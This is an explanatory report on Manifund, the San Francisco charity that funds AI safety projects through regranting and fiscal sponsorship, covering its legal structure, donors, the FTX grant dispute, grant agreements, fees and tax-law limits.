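# Manifund's donors, funding sources and role as a fiscal sponsor

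## What is Manifund, and which legal body holds the money?

Manifund is a small charity in San Francisco that passes donations on as grants. Most of its money goes to AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Researchers and founders post funding proposals publicly on its website. Donors can fund those proposals directly or give a budget to an expert who picks projects for them. By its own count, Manifund had sent $18 million to 520 projects by late November 2026.

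Manifund is the working name of Manifold for Charity, a legal body formed in 2022 with the federal tax number (EIN) 88-3668801. It is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of US tax law, so American donors can deduct their gifts to it from their taxable income. Much of Manifund's usefulness to donors comes from this deduction, which they wouldn't get by giving directly to an individual. A programmer in Ohio who gives $1,000 to Manifold for Charity can usually deduct it, but she can't if she sends the money straight to a graduate student whose project she likes.

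### A side project of a prediction market

The charity took its name from Manifold Markets, a company that runs a prediction market, where people bet on future events with a play currency called mana. The company created the charity so that its traders could turn their winnings into real donations. The FTX Future Fund approved a $500,000 grant for the idea around April 2022. The fund was the philanthropic arm of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed later that year. The essay *What happened to impact markets* describes the charity at this stage as "just a side project of Manifold".

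Manifund began in early 2023. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten (ACX), wanted to try a new way of funding small forecasting projects. Austin Chen, a founder of Manifold and now Manifund's chief executive, brought in Rachel Weinberg to build the site, and the two had a first version running within two weeks. They then had little to do for months while the funded projects were under way. During that time, Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of the Future Fund, asked whether they would run a regranting program like the one the Future Fund had tried, and he put them in touch with a donor.

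In regranting, a donor gives a grant budget to chosen individuals, called regrantors, who decide which projects to fund. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* reports that one regrantor, Joel Becker, spent $7,200 of his budget in October 2023 on five weeks of work by Rob Long, an AI consciousness researcher who would otherwise have been applying for jobs. Long founded a research organization on AI consciousness a year later.

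When it announced regranting in 2023, Manifund called itself "the charitable arm of Manifold Markets". That description fits its history but blurs the legal difference between the company and the charity. Manifold Markets is a business with investors, while Manifold for Charity has no shareholders and is legally barred from paying out profits to private owners. According to Manifund's review of 2023, the Future Fund made a large investment in the company's first funding round and gave the charity a grant. Someone who donates through Manifund today gives to the charity and acquires no stake in the company.

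The charity still had dealings with Manifold. It kept running the program that turns mana into donations, by then capped at $10,000 a month, and in the winter of 2023–24 it put up three prizes of about $10,000 each for community projects that served Manifold's users.

### The programs

Regranting is Manifund's best-known program. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants made by 22 regrantors by mid-2026. Regrantors account for $5.64 million of the $18 million shown on Manifund's home page, a bit under a third.

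Open project fundraising works like Kickstarter. Anyone can post a proposal with a minimum amount and a deadline, and Manifund pays out if donors' offers reach the minimum in time.

Impact certificates are shares in a charitable project. Investors buy them at the start, and a funder may buy them later if the project did some good. Manifund's *Impact certificates* gives the example of an investor, Ivan, who pays $3,000 for half of a pandemic-forecasting project. The project works, a foundation decides it was worth $18,000, and Ivan sells his half for $9,000. He may only donate the $6,000 profit to charity, not keep it. Manifund was founded because of certificates, but in early 2024 it reported that investors were hard to find and that it had not yet seen certificates lead to better funding decisions.

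The fourth program is a payment service for ACX Grants, Alexander's grant rounds. According to Manifund's *Why self fund your regranting*, he ran the first round in 2021, concluded that "Sending money is terrible", and had Manifund handle the payouts for later ones.

Beyond these, Manifund runs a San Francisco workspace called Mox, a startup incubator and a fellowship for video creators.

### Fiscal sponsors and donor-advised funds

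Two further terms matter for the question of who owns the money, because Manifund works a little like each of them.

A fiscal sponsor is a charity that receives and administers money for a person or project without its own tax exemption. Northeastern University School of Law's *Nonprofit QA Resource Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) describes a community garden that becomes a program of an established foundation. The gardeners tend the garden and raise funds, while the foundation handles the administration. The foundation also owns the garden's assets, and its board can change the program's direction. In another model, the "preapproved grant," the project stays outside the sponsor and receives grants from it. Manifund's grants to researchers look much more like this second model, since the researcher does not become part of the charity.

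Even there, the sponsor can't simply pass donations on to the project. NYLPI's *Fiscal Sponsorship* (2020), a guide from a New York public-interest law group, says the key requirement of a legitimate arrangement is that the sponsor keep "discretion and control" over what donors give for the project, so that the money serves only charitable purposes.

A donor-advised fund (DAF) is an account at a charity, called the sponsoring organization. The donor gives the money to the charity but can still advise where it goes. Someone who sells a business in December might put $50,000 into a DAF, take the tax deduction that year, and spend the next five years suggesting which charities should receive the money. Orem, Ayoola and O'Shea explain in *Donor-Advised Funds (DAFs)* that the sponsoring organization has legal control over the assets once they are in the account. Sponsors typically reserve the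 right to deny a donor's recommendation, according to *Flexible Giving*, a guide from FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator.

Manifund's donor accounts closely resemble this. On its 2024 Form 990, the public return that most US charities file with the IRS each year, Manifold for Charity ticked the box for organizations that maintain donor-advised funds or similar accounts, according to data republished by the website Siviq. The same return shows that it gave $279,583 that year to MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers.

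### What happens to a $10,000 gift

Suppose a donor wants to give $10,000 to an independent AI safety researcher who isn't affiliated with a charity, but doesn't yet know which researcher to choose.

The donor starts by paying the money to Manifold for Charity. This is the first step in the sequence that Manifund laid out when it launched regranting in July 2023, and legally it is the big one. The gift is complete. The charity owns the $10,000 from here on, and the donor can claim the deduction without waiting for a grant. (Manifund asks larger donors for 5% towards its own costs, which this example leaves aside.)

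On the website the donor now sees a balance of $10,000. This is the amount of the charity's money that the donor may still direct, and the donor can't ask for it back. The site makes it look like a bank balance. For example, one user's public ledger shows a $100 deposit to "Manifund Bank" followed by a $100 donation to a project. Northeastern University School of Law warns that a sponsor's financial difficulties can hurt the projects it sponsors, and the same would seem to apply to unspent balances.

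Next the donor assigns the balance to a posted project, a named regrantor, or a general pool that Manifund uses to recruit new regrantors and add to the budgets of good ones. Our donor picks a regrantor. The charity still owns the $10,000. The regrantor gains a say in how it is used but receives nothing personally.

Manifund's *Ways to give* says that donors cannot keep a veto over a regrantor's grants. Manifund thinks the extra coordination would burden everyone involved "without meaningfully improving the quality of our grants". Legally, a charity has to keep the final decision for itself, so it could hardly promise a donor control over its grants. But it could still consult the donor before each payment and normally follow the answer, which is roughly how an ordinary donor-advised fund works. Manifund chose not to, because the point of regranting is that someone who knows the field decides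 quickly. Donors who dislike that can assign the balance to a project they have picked themselves.

The regrantor then finds the researcher and recommends a grant, with a written explanation that Manifund publishes. Regrantors can write the proposal on a recipient's behalf, while ordinary donors can only support proposals that an applicant has posted. The researcher signs a grant agreement that limits her to charitable uses. According to Manifold for Charity's *Process for selecting grantees*, the charity's staff then check that the grant is legal, benefits the public and fits the charity's mission.

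Manifund wrote on an older version of its regranting page that regrantors "independently make grant decisions" and that it would "strongly defer" to them, though it could veto a grant for any reason. On a newer version, it wrote that regrantors "recommend" grants, which Manifund reviews and pays, and that it expects to defer to them "often". The newer wording is closer to the legal position. At the end of 2023, regrantors offered more money than the program had left, and Manifund rejected two grants that it would have approved at other times.

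If the staff approve, they credit $10,000 to the researcher's Manifund account. She then asks to withdraw it, and Manifund sends the money by bank transfer. The same pattern appears in Manifund's ledger for one recipient, where $3,000 came in for the visa fees of an American researcher joining the UK's AI Security Institute and $3,000 went out, leaving a balance of zero. In 2023 Manifund expected most regrants to take under two weeks from the first conversation.

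The money becomes the researcher's when it reaches her bank, subject to the agreement she signed. Her position is less clear after the grant is credited but before she withdraws it. The signed agreement and approved grant may well give her a claim, but the cash is still in the charity's account, and Manifund can still stop the payment because it reviews grants before fulfilling withdrawal requests. The charity also treated any approved money still awaiting withdrawal at the end of 2024 as its own, since it reported no grants payable.

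The charity also holds some money that it says it owes to others. Manifund's user pages show a "cash balance" next to the "charity balance", and at the end of 2024 the charity reported $157,508 as an escrow liability. It explained on the return that it was holding cash balances left over from the original design of impact certificates, in the forecasting round for Alexander.

### How much passes through the charity

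Manifold for Charity's three published returns show fast growth from a small base.

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $0.50m | $0.04m | $0.46m |
| 2023 | $3.04m | $2.63m | $0.87m |
| 2024 | $4.22m | $3.41m | $1.68m |

The 2022 revenue matches the Future Fund's $500,000 grant, and the charity spent almost none of it that year. The jump in revenue in 2023 came with regranting. In 2024, contributions made up $3.94 million of the $4.22 million in revenue, and program fees and investment income made up the rest. The charity made $3.12 million in grants that year.

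The 2024 return is also the most recent one on Siviq and in Grantable's *Manifold for Charity Inc*, a similar profile built from IRS data. Later figures have to come from Manifund itself. Manifund describes its finances as public, but its home page shows running totals, which can't replace annual accounts.

The charity's expenses from 2022 through 2024 add up to about $6.1 million. If $18 million had gone to projects by late November 2026, then roughly $12 million of it went out in the 23 months after the latest return, or more than $6 million a year. The two counts may not match exactly, since Manifund also makes loans and investments, which a charity does not book as expenses. Even so, Manifund seems to have roughly doubled in size since that return, so the return is probably a poor guide to how much money it handles now.

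Its mix of income may also have shifted. In March 2026, Manifund (2026) reported in *The Fox Says* that Mox had brought in $600,000 in revenue since its launch a year earlier, and projected $1.4 million for 2026, mostly from memberships and office rent. The budget does not specify which legal body records that income. If it is Manifold for Charity, the charity's tax returns for 2025 and 2026 will show that it earns a noticeable share of its money from customers.

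## Who supplies the money?

In 2023, Manifold offered mana to anyone who could suggest or introduce a new donor to its charity. It also listed the sources of the charity's first $2.4 million.

| Source | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| One anonymous donor | $1.5m | Regranting |
| FTX Future Fund | $500,000 | Letting Manifold traders donate their winnings |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $400,000 | Unrestricted |
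| A wedding | about $10,000 | Not stated |

Manifold hoped to raise about $10 million in total by the end of that year, but the charity's combined revenue for 2022 and 2023 was about a third of that amount.

Manifund calls the anonymous donor "D". D came to Manifund in May 2023, apparently through Aschenbrenner's introduction. The donor liked the Future Fund's regranting program and wanted to choose which regrantors to fund. D picked five people, including Aschenbrenner, each with a budget of up to about $400,000. Aschenbrenner spent $400,000 on computing and other costs for research on aligning language models. At a review that September, D thought the grants were somewhat better than expected and was open to funding another year.

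Manifund thought five regrantors were too few, so it added eleven more with budgets of about $50,000 each. It funded these budgets mostly from its grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grantmaker that supports AI safety work. The eleven budgets add up to about $550,000, but Manifund set aside $400,000 because it expected some regrantors to drop out or spend little. SFF had let Manifund use the grant for anything, including salaries, and Manifund seems to have given most of it away.

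Manifund had less success with larger institutions. Its *OpenPhil Grant Application* asked Open Philanthropy, a major AI safety funder now called Coefficient Giving, to pay for more regrantors, bigger budgets for the good ones and a third employee. The application failed, as did pitches to Lightspeed and the startup incubator Y Combinator.

### The FTX grant

FTX's bankruptcy estate and Manifund have been in litigation for years over the $500,000 Manifund received from the Future Fund. Austin Chen gave his side in comments in 2026, writing that the money was a grant, not an investment, and that Manifund spent about two years distributing most of it to charities and charitable projects. The largest amounts were about $61,000 for GiveWell, $38,000 for the Long-Term Future Fund and $27,000 for Rethink Priorities. Manifund offered to return what was left, but the case was still open, so apparently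 no money has been returned yet.

Piancey (2026), in *Manifund hires Caroline Ellison while fighting FTX over $1.5M*, puts the disputed sum at three times the $500,000 grant. Chen's comments cover only the grant. The larger figure might include the Future Fund's separate investment in Manifold Markets, but this is a guess.

A settlement could cost much less than either figure. Chen pointed to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong. It received about $4.2 million from the Future Fund, eventually returned about $1.7 million, and spent perhaps $0.6 million more on legal fees. Returning the same share of Manifund's grant would cost about $200,000. Chen put Manifund's unrestricted net assets at about $400,000, enough to cover that amount but not the full grant. He was considering a large personal donation to Manifund to help resolve the lawsuit.

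The case drew attention in September 2026, when Manifund announced that it had hired Caroline Ellison, who had led FTX's sister trading firm, Alameda Research, and served a prison sentence over the collapse. Chen and Carol (2026) list Chen's "keen debt to the FTX Future Fund" among his reasons for hiring her in *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund*. ("Carol" is the pseudonym Ellison had been using at work.) Twelve days later, Toon (2026) reported that the hire had backfired in *FTX and Alameda Research still causing the effective altruists problems*. The hire may also make fundraising harder. Chen worried that most people would still not want to work with Manifund even if it returned the whole grant.

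### Regranting budgets since 2023

Manifund launched regranting with 14 regrantors and had 16 by the end of 2023. Its later rounds were similar in size, but it has said much less about who paid for them.

| Cycle | Money available | Regranted | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1.9m | $1.9m | D ($1.5m), and mainly SFF for the rest |
| 2024 | Unclear | about $1.2m | Not named |
| 2025 | $2.1m | $2.0m | Not named |
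| 2026 | $2m to $5m sought | Unclear | Outside donors and regrantors themselves |

The 2024 figure of about $1.2 million is an estimate. It is the $5.1 million in total regrants that Manifund showed by mid-2026, minus the 2023 and 2025 cycles.

Manifund does not appear to have said who paid for the 2024 round, but it probably wasn't Coefficient Giving. Chen, who was in a position to know, wrote in 2026 that Manifund had "never received a grant from CG". When it announced the 2025 round, Manifund also told regrantors that its donors weren't keen to pay for things Open Philanthropy would otherwise fund, which would be odd if Open Philanthropy had been the main donor the year before. D may have given again, or the money may have come from someone else.

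Manifund had raised $2.25 million for 2025 when it named its first ten regrantors. It did not name the donors, but it said it was looking for people who give $50,000 or more a year, worry about AI and don't want to spend much time learning the field. Such a donor could fund the whole program, add to the budgets of particular regrantors or nominate new ones. Thirteen regrantors eventually gave away about $2 million, a little less than the amount raised, perhaps because the $2.25 million included the 5% that donors contributed towards Manifund's own costs.

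For 2026, Manifund asked for at least $2 million, enough to run a similar program again. Its more ambitious plan would cost $5 million. Fifteen proven regrantors would start with $200,000 each and twenty others with $50,000 each, for a total of $4 million. The other $1 million would presumably top up the budgets of those who do well. Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors* lists more than 30 people, many of whom had already agreed. Each would get $50,000 if Manifund raised $2 million.

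Manifund does not appear to have announced how much it raised for 2026, or from whom. The totals on its website suggest that little of the new money had been granted by late November. Regrantors had given $5.2 million at the time of the appeal, in the second half of the year, and $5.64 million by then. Those totals count only grants made, so a large donation could still be unspent in regrantors' accounts.

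### Regrantors who bring their own money

Part of the 2026 money should come from the regrantors themselves. Manifund now lets anyone with at least $50,000 to donate that year join as a self-funded regrantor, who supplies all or part of their own budget.

Manifund aims the offer partly at employees of AI companies. It says many of its best regrantors worked at AI labs and had good judgment about projects but no available money "until now". It wants them to fund part of their own budgets while Manifund handles the payments and paperwork.

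Manifund gives several reasons for someone with $50,000 to donate through it rather than without its help. The main one is that many of the best grants go to people who aren't charities, such as an independent researcher or someone changing careers, and an ordinary donor-advised fund can't easily pay them. Manifund also offers a stream of proposals and the company of other regrantors, and it argues that a published explanation of a grant can attract more money to the project. Its example is a review of AI safety research that began with an $8,000 regrant from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Chen mentioned the review in a forum post, and Coefficient Giving then paid for the rest.

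Leo Gao, an AI researcher, was the pilot donor. According to *Find funding fast*, he messaged Manifund, "hi i would like help with the logistics of microgranting", followed up with a document, and launched the program the same day. His case shows that Manifund can quickly set up a program for a willing donor, but not how many lab employees want one.

Manifund expects much more money from such people. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. This projection depends on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public. It also covers causes of every kind, so it gives little indication of how much will reach AI safety, let alone Manifund. But Manifund's highest target for 2026 is only about $5 million, so a few dozen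 lab employees could greatly increase its budget.

Regranting serves a different purpose when regrantors supply their own money. D's gift funded regrantors who knew the field better than the donor did. A self-funded regrantor already knows the field and mostly needs legal and administrative services. Manifund's regranting totals may therefore grow even if no outside donor trusts it with more money.

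### ACX Grants, separate funds and small donors

Chen estimated that Manifund moved about $10 million in a year. Regranting accounts for perhaps $2 million of that, so most of the money comes in some other way.

ACX Grants is one of the larger sources. For the 2024 round, Scott Alexander and his judges directed $1.35 million to 33 projects. The money came from several donors whom Manifund does not name. Manifund described collecting it from various donor-advised funds as the biggest operational burden of the round. If all $1.35 million passed through the charity in 2024, it made up more than two-fifths of the charity's grants that year.

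Some money comes from separate funds that use Manifund's legal status and payment system. Jueyan Zhang of AISTOF, an AI safety fund, has arranged $1.15 million in investments and loans through Manifund. Marcus Abramovitch is a former hedge fund manager who has been a regrantor since 2023, and his Falcon Fund seeks its own donations. Another new fund, which makes small AI safety grants, recruited him and two other Manifund regrantors as its first reviewers.

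Mox has its own backers. Manifund reported in March 2026 that the workspace had received about $300,000 from Craig Falls and EAIF, a fund for building the effective altruism community, and another $500,000 from Manifund itself. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.)

Small donors supply much less. In 2023, about forty people with no prior relationship to Manifund gave $95,000 to posted projects. Dylan Mavrides gave the most, $25,000, all of it to one independent researcher. Manifund's list of its top ten individual donors that year totals $100,740, more than all forty gave, so the list must include money other than these donations, perhaps purchases of impact certificates.

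There are signs that small donors have given more since 2023. Lightcone Infrastructure raised $238,000 on the site, including $135,000 from regrantors. The other $103,000 is more than all the small donors gave in 2023. But Lightcone is well known and may not be typical. Forethought, a research group, raised $365,000, all from regrantors.

### Matching pools and quadratic funding

A matching pool is money set aside to add to small donors' gifts by a stated rule. In March 2026, an anonymous donor offered to match gifts to Mox one-to-one, up to $100,000, as long as Mox raised at least $50,000.

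The anonymous donor would match other gifts to Mox dollar for dollar, up to $100,000, but only if those gifts totaled at least $50,000. A total of $49,000 would bring no match, while $50,000 would bring another $50,000. The gift that brings the total to $50,000 is therefore worth far more to Mox than its face value. For small donors, the value of the match also depends on whether the anonymous donor would have given Mox the money anyway.

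Quadratic funding is a more complicated kind of match that rewards projects for having many supporters. At the end of 2023, Manifund listed it among things to try. By 2026, Manifund listed it among past experiments but did not give the size or backer of any round.

The standard rule is to take the square root of each gift, add the roots together and square the result. The pool pays the difference between that number and what the donors gave:

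match = (√gift₁ + √gift₂ + …)² − (gift₁ + gift₂ + …)

Suppose nine people give $100 each to project A. The square root of each gift is 10, the nine roots add up to 90, and 90 squared is 8,100. Subtracting the $900 the donors gave leaves a match of $7,200. If four people give $400 each to project B, the same calculation gives $6,400 minus $1,600, or a match of $4,800. If the pool holds only $3,000, a quarter of the $12,000 the rule calls for, each project gets a quarter of its match. Project A then gets $1,800 and project B gets $1,200, even though A's donors gave less.

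A single donor gets no match, however large the gift, which gives people a reason to cheat. Someone who splits $900 across nine fake accounts would attract the same match as nine real people, so whoever runs the round has to check who the donors are.

### The Timaeus calculation

An anonymous donor, D, supplied most of the money for Manifund's best-known success, a 2023 grant to Timaeus that is also its strongest pitch to donors. Timaeus was a new group that studied how structure forms inside AI models during training. Four regrantors gave it $143,000, of which Evan Hubinger gave $100,000 from a budget that D had funded.

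In June 2026, Timaeus announced that it was merging into a new organization, Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats Timaeus as if it had been a startup and asks what its first investors would have earned. The sum goes like this:

1. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023 from all its funders.
2. Manifund credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's $160 million, or $32 million.
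3. $32 million is about 53 times $599,700.
4. Manifund's $143,000, multiplied by 53, comes to $7.6 million.

That is more than the $5.2 million all Manifund regrantors had given by then. Manifund concludes that the Timaeus grant alone would have paid back the whole program.

The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on two choices. The first is to give Timaeus 20% of the credit, which Manifund calls conservative because about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus. The conclusion still holds at 14%, but not much below that.

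Second, Manifund assumes that Timaeus "sold" the same share of its impact every year. This lets Manifund compare the amounts raised directly, without knowing the share. But startups normally issue new shares in each round, which shrinks earlier investors' stakes. If Timaeus had sold 20% of itself in new shares in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, the 2023 investors would have kept about half their original stake. Their return would be about 27-fold, and Manifund's $143,000 would be worth $3.9 million, less than the cost of the program.

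A more obvious complaint is that Manifund picked the winner in hindsight, out of 201 funded projects. This is only partly fair, because venture capital funds also depend on a few big winners, and if one grant really did repay the whole program, it did so however the other 200 turned out. But a donor can infer very little from one extreme success in three years about what the next $2 million will do. Nor does the success show that Manifund is better than other funders. SFF gave Timaeus $455,000 in the same year, and by the same calculation SFF's stake would be worth about $24 million.

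A more serious problem is that the sum measures what a later funder was willing to pay. A startup's share price can also be wrong, but the company's profits or losses eventually test it. The $160 million grant is a cost, and it reflects Coefficient Giving's opinion of what Resolution will achieve. If much more AI money enters the field, later grants will grow, and every early grant will seem to have earned a higher return even if the research is no better.

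Manifund's role in getting Timaeus started is easier to defend. Richardson notes in *What makes a good "regrant"?* that Manifund's regrantors were not Timaeus's biggest funders but were its first, which let it begin months earlier. Timaeus's founder, Jesse Hoogland, agrees. Manifund also thinks that public comments from Hubinger and another regrantor helped Timaeus win its SFF grant. The earlier start and a useful endorsement are good results for $143,000, but they fall far short of $7.6 million.

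### What donors' anonymity hides

Manifund says on its website that "Everything about Manifund is public", including its grant proposals and finances. For regrants this is close to true. Anyone can see who recommended a grant, who received it, how much they received and usually why the grant was made. Manifund says that publishing this information lets people criticize decisions, holds regrantors to account and gives them a track record. Chen went further in 2023, writing that in an ideal world almost no information would be private.

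Manifund publishes its grants but lets the people who supply the budgets stay anonymous, and it has explained the first policy in far more detail than the second. The closest it came to explaining the anonymity in the 2023 discussion was Chen's guess that D didn't have the time or interest to talk with regrantors, which would explain D's distance from the program but not the anonymity. Donors often want privacy for ordinary reasons, such as avoiding a flood of requests, and American charities generally don't have to publish their donors' names.

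D's anonymity matters because D chose the five people who controlled most of the 2023 money. At least two of them worked at Anthropic. When Hubinger funded Timaeus, he disclosed that he had mentored its founder, so readers could take that into account. But readers don't know whether D had ties to any of the regrantors or grantees, or a financial interest in an AI company. They also don't know whether the 2024 and 2025 rounds had many donors or only D.

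## How does Manifund pay people and projects that are not charities?

Suppose a family foundation wants to give $10,000 to a physicist who has quit her job to study AI safety on her own. The foundation can legally do this, but the IRS must usually approve its procedure for choosing recipients first. A foundation that makes the grant without the required approval owes a tax of 20% of the grant. Most private foundations therefore avoid grants to individuals, according to OpenGrants' *Fiscal Sponsorship for Grant Seekers*.

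The rules for donor-advised funds are even stricter. If a charity pays an individual from a donor-advised fund it runs, US law charges the charity a 20% tax on the payment, and the charity can't avoid the tax by getting its procedure approved. Manifund tells prospective donors that someone like the physicist would have to find a fiscal sponsor on her own.

Manifund avoids both problems because the foundation or donor-advised fund makes an ordinary gift to Manifund, which is a charity, and Manifund then makes its own grant to the physicist. This only works if Manifund really decides whether to make the grant.

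### Keeping the gift charitable

The main legal authority is the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 68-489* (1968), about a charity that gave money to groups without 501(c)(3) status. The charity kept its own status because it funded only specific projects that furthered its own purposes, retained control and discretion over the money, and kept records showing charitable use. Under an earlier ruling, charities should keep similar records when the recipient is an individual.

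A charity that just forwards donations is a "conduit". Its donors can lose their tax deductions, and NYLPI warns that a foundation that gives through it could also owe a tax. The charity itself can lose its exempt status. In *Determination Letter 201520013* (2015), the IRS revoked one charity's status and found that it had acted as a conduit for a foreign organization.

Early on, a Manifund staff member wrote in Manifold for Charity's *Legal notes international payments fiscal sponsorship* that the team already asked whether each grant would benefit the public, but that this wasn't enough because "It needs to be documented." The suggested fix was a written comment on each approval explaining why the project passed.

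Manifund's grant agreements now include a line for the project's public benefit. The *Grant Agreement* for Seer, a software library for interpretability research with AI agents, lists this as "AI safety (technical/scientific research)". The attached project description is one sentence long, and the questions about the team and the use of the money are unanswered. Manifund may hold other records, and a research tool is easy to justify as charitable. For a less obviously charitable project, a category label would be weak evidence of public benefit.

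### Two models of sponsorship

Lawyers call the community garden's kind of sponsorship Model A and the preapproved grant Model C. A Model A sponsor employs the project's staff and is liable if something goes wrong, while a Model C project handles its own taxes and liabilities. Petkeviciute, Sattely and Squire (2023) surveyed 100 American sponsors for *Fiscal Sponsor Field Scan 2023* and found that 72% practiced Model A and 68% Model C, with many offering both.

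Manifund's agreement fits Model C because recipients are responsible for their own activities and are not Manifund's employees or agents. But Manifund often makes a single grant, whereas a typical Model C sponsor collects donations for a project over months or years and pays them out on request.

Manifund also departs from the standard advice, given by NYLPI, that funding proposals should come from the sponsor rather than the project, which helps show that the sponsor is in charge. On Manifund's website, the researcher usually writes the proposal and argues for it in the comments. Manifund therefore has to rely more on its later review to show that it has control.

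Tax returns don't show whether Manifund is a fiscal sponsor. Any 501(c)(3) can be one, and Form 990 has no question about it, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Fiscal Sponsorship Is On the Rise* (2023). In the early legal notes, the staff member had doubts about sponsoring the Long-Term Future Fund, another AI safety grantmaker. New charities sometimes fall a bit short on their own paperwork, the staff member argued, but an organization that sells legal compliance as a service should meet a higher standard. The same argument applies to Manifund's current offer to handle "all the fiscal sponsorship logistics" for self-funded regrantors.

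### From proposal to payment

By July 2026, Manifund's *Grant Agreement* stated that the charity "has not yet decided to give this grant" and may still refuse to give it after the recipient signs. The Seer agreement, from March, did not have this clause. Both versions describe the grant as a maximum sum, payable only if the charity has the money.

The new clause helps Manifund show that it keeps discretion over its grants. It also weakens any claim a researcher might have to a grant that hasn't been paid yet, so she probably shouldn't resign from her job as soon as she signs.

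Most recipients can sign an agreement on the website. Manifund has used separate agreements for organizations and for people who need different terms or want to stay anonymous.

Payment times are uncertain. A machine-written summary in Longterm Wiki's *Manifund* gives under a week, while Manifund estimated in 2023 that most regrants took under two weeks. A week is plausible for a simple grant. For example, the recipient and Austin Chen signed the Seer agreement on the same day. But Manifund does not appear to have published data on actual payment times.

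Some of the terms matter more once the money arrives:

- **Tax.** The grant may count as taxable income, and Manifund won't increase it to cover the bill. A researcher who gets $10,000 and owes a quarter of it in tax has $7,500 left for her work.
- **Reports.** She must send a progress report every six months and a final report, but only if Manifund asks for them.
- **Unspent money.** She must return whatever is left at the end of the grant period. That period has no fixed end date, since it runs until she marks the project complete.

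Manifund can demand repayment if the recipient misuses the grant, gives misleading information or stops work. If the recipient keeps working but makes poor progress, Manifund can recover only the unspent money. The recipient also needs written permission for any substantial change to the project.

Organizations face stricter terms than individuals. An August 2026 version of Manifund's *Grant Agreement* requires the recipient to keep records of its spending and show them on request. A rural women's group in Cameroon had signed this version, but Manifund had not. The recipient may pass the grant to someone else to carry out the project but remains responsible for it. According to the early legal notes, all foreign recipients needed to track their spending, but the July agreement for individuals has no such clause.

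### The 5% charge

Manifund says on its donation page that it could raise money for its operations separately, but prefers its 5% charge because donors' willingness to pay shows whether its work is worth the cost. It says it should stop if the work is not.

OpenGrants gives average charges of 7% for Model C and 12% for Model A, which it attributes to the groups behind the 2023 survey. On a $10,000 gift, the difference looks like this:

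| Arrangement | Charge | Left for the project | Typical services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifund (5%) | $500 | $9,500 | Proposal page, review, agreement and payment |
| Average Model C (7%) | $700 | $9,300 | Accepting donations and making grants, with limited administrative help |
| Average Model A (12%) | $1,200 | $8,800 | Payroll, benefits, insurance, bookkeeping and grant reports |

The fairest comparison is with Model C, where Manifund saves this project $200. Manifund's charge is low but not extraordinary. Northeastern University School of Law gives 4–9% as the usual range for Model C, and Fiscal Sponsor Directory's *Directory facts* lists 5–10% as the most common charge overall. Large projects can pay less than 5% elsewhere. Social Good Fund's *Sponsorship Admin Cost* lists a Model C charge that starts at 6.5% and falls to 3% above $1.5 million a year.

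Model A costs more because the sponsor does much more. An independent researcher has little use for payroll services, but a group with five employees might find paying 12% cheaper than doing everything itself.

A 5% charge would have covered Manifund's costs in 2024, apart from grants and a conference that paid for itself, if Manifund had collected it on every donation. Contributions that year were $3.94 million, so the charge would have raised about $197,000. Manifund spent $289,000 on things other than grants, including $162,000 on The Curve, an AI conference that brought in $168,000. Without the conference, that spending was about $128,000. By comparison, about half of the smaller sponsors in the 2023 survey failed to recover their full costs. Manifund's low spending in 2024 helped, and a larger staff would require either more donations or a higher charge.

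### Who received the 2024 grants

According to Siviq's copy of the 2024 return, that year's $3.12 million in grants went to three groups of recipients:

| Recipients | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US organizations | $1.58m | 51% |
| US individuals | $1.13m | 36% |
| Recipients abroad | $0.42m | 13% |

Individuals in the US received more than a third of the money, which supports Manifund's claim that it reaches people whom ordinary donor-advised funds can't easily pay. But half went to American organizations, most of them charities that a donor-advised fund could have paid without Manifund. For those grants, Manifund mainly offers its regrantors' judgment and its website.

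Some of the organizations on the list received money only on behalf of other groups. Ashgro, a fiscal sponsor for AI safety projects, received about $129,000 for three of them: the research group Apart, a training program called AI Safety Camp, and Cadenza Labs. Rethink Priorities received $19,160 for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior. Players Philanthropy Fund received $12,500 for Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a Spanish-speaking group that studies global catastrophes. Kindora's *Manifold for Charity* also shows $144,650 going to Ashgro for Timaeus.

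Manifund does not appear to have explained why it pays some groups through other fiscal sponsors, but the likely reason is that these groups needed administrative support as well as a grant. A team with employees and several funders needs an organization to run its payroll and collect its donations, and Manifund's standard agreement provides neither service. If a group already has a sponsor, it makes sense to send the money there. This also makes Manifund's job easier, because the sponsor is a charity that must itself make sure the money serves charitable purposes.

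The drawback is that the project may pay fees to both sponsors. If Manifund takes 5% of a $10,000 gift and the second sponsor takes the average fee of 7% from the rest, the project receives $8,835.

### Political advocacy

In July 2023, Holly Elmore asked Manifund's donors to fund a campaign for a moratorium on the most advanced AI. She wanted to organize public pressure because she thought AI safety groups depended so much on AI companies' cooperation that they couldn't speak plainly. In a later comment on Manifund (2023), she worried that the proposal was "out of scope" because it involved political advocacy. Manifund wasn't sure how much of the work a charity could fund, and Elmore set up a GoFundMe page for individual donors.

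By law, a charity can't support or oppose candidates, so Manifund couldn't pay Elmore to campaign for a senator who favored a moratorium. It may fund some lobbying, meaning attempts to influence legislation, as long as this isn't a "substantial part" of its activities, according to Political Law Briefing (2026). General advocacy is less restricted. Council on Foundations' *Rules of Advocacy & Lobbying* distinguishes it from attempts to influence a particular piece of legislation. Elmore could hold a rally about the dangers of AI without lobbying, but if she asked the crowd to call Congress about a specific bill, the cost would count as lobbying.

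"Substantial" is vague, so a charity can choose a test based on its spending instead. This expenditure test lets a charity spend up to 20% of the first $500,000 of its charitable spending on lobbying, and lower percentages of anything above that. If all of Manifold for Charity's 2024 spending counted, its limit would have been about $320,000, of which no more than $80,000 could have gone toward urging the public to contact legislators.

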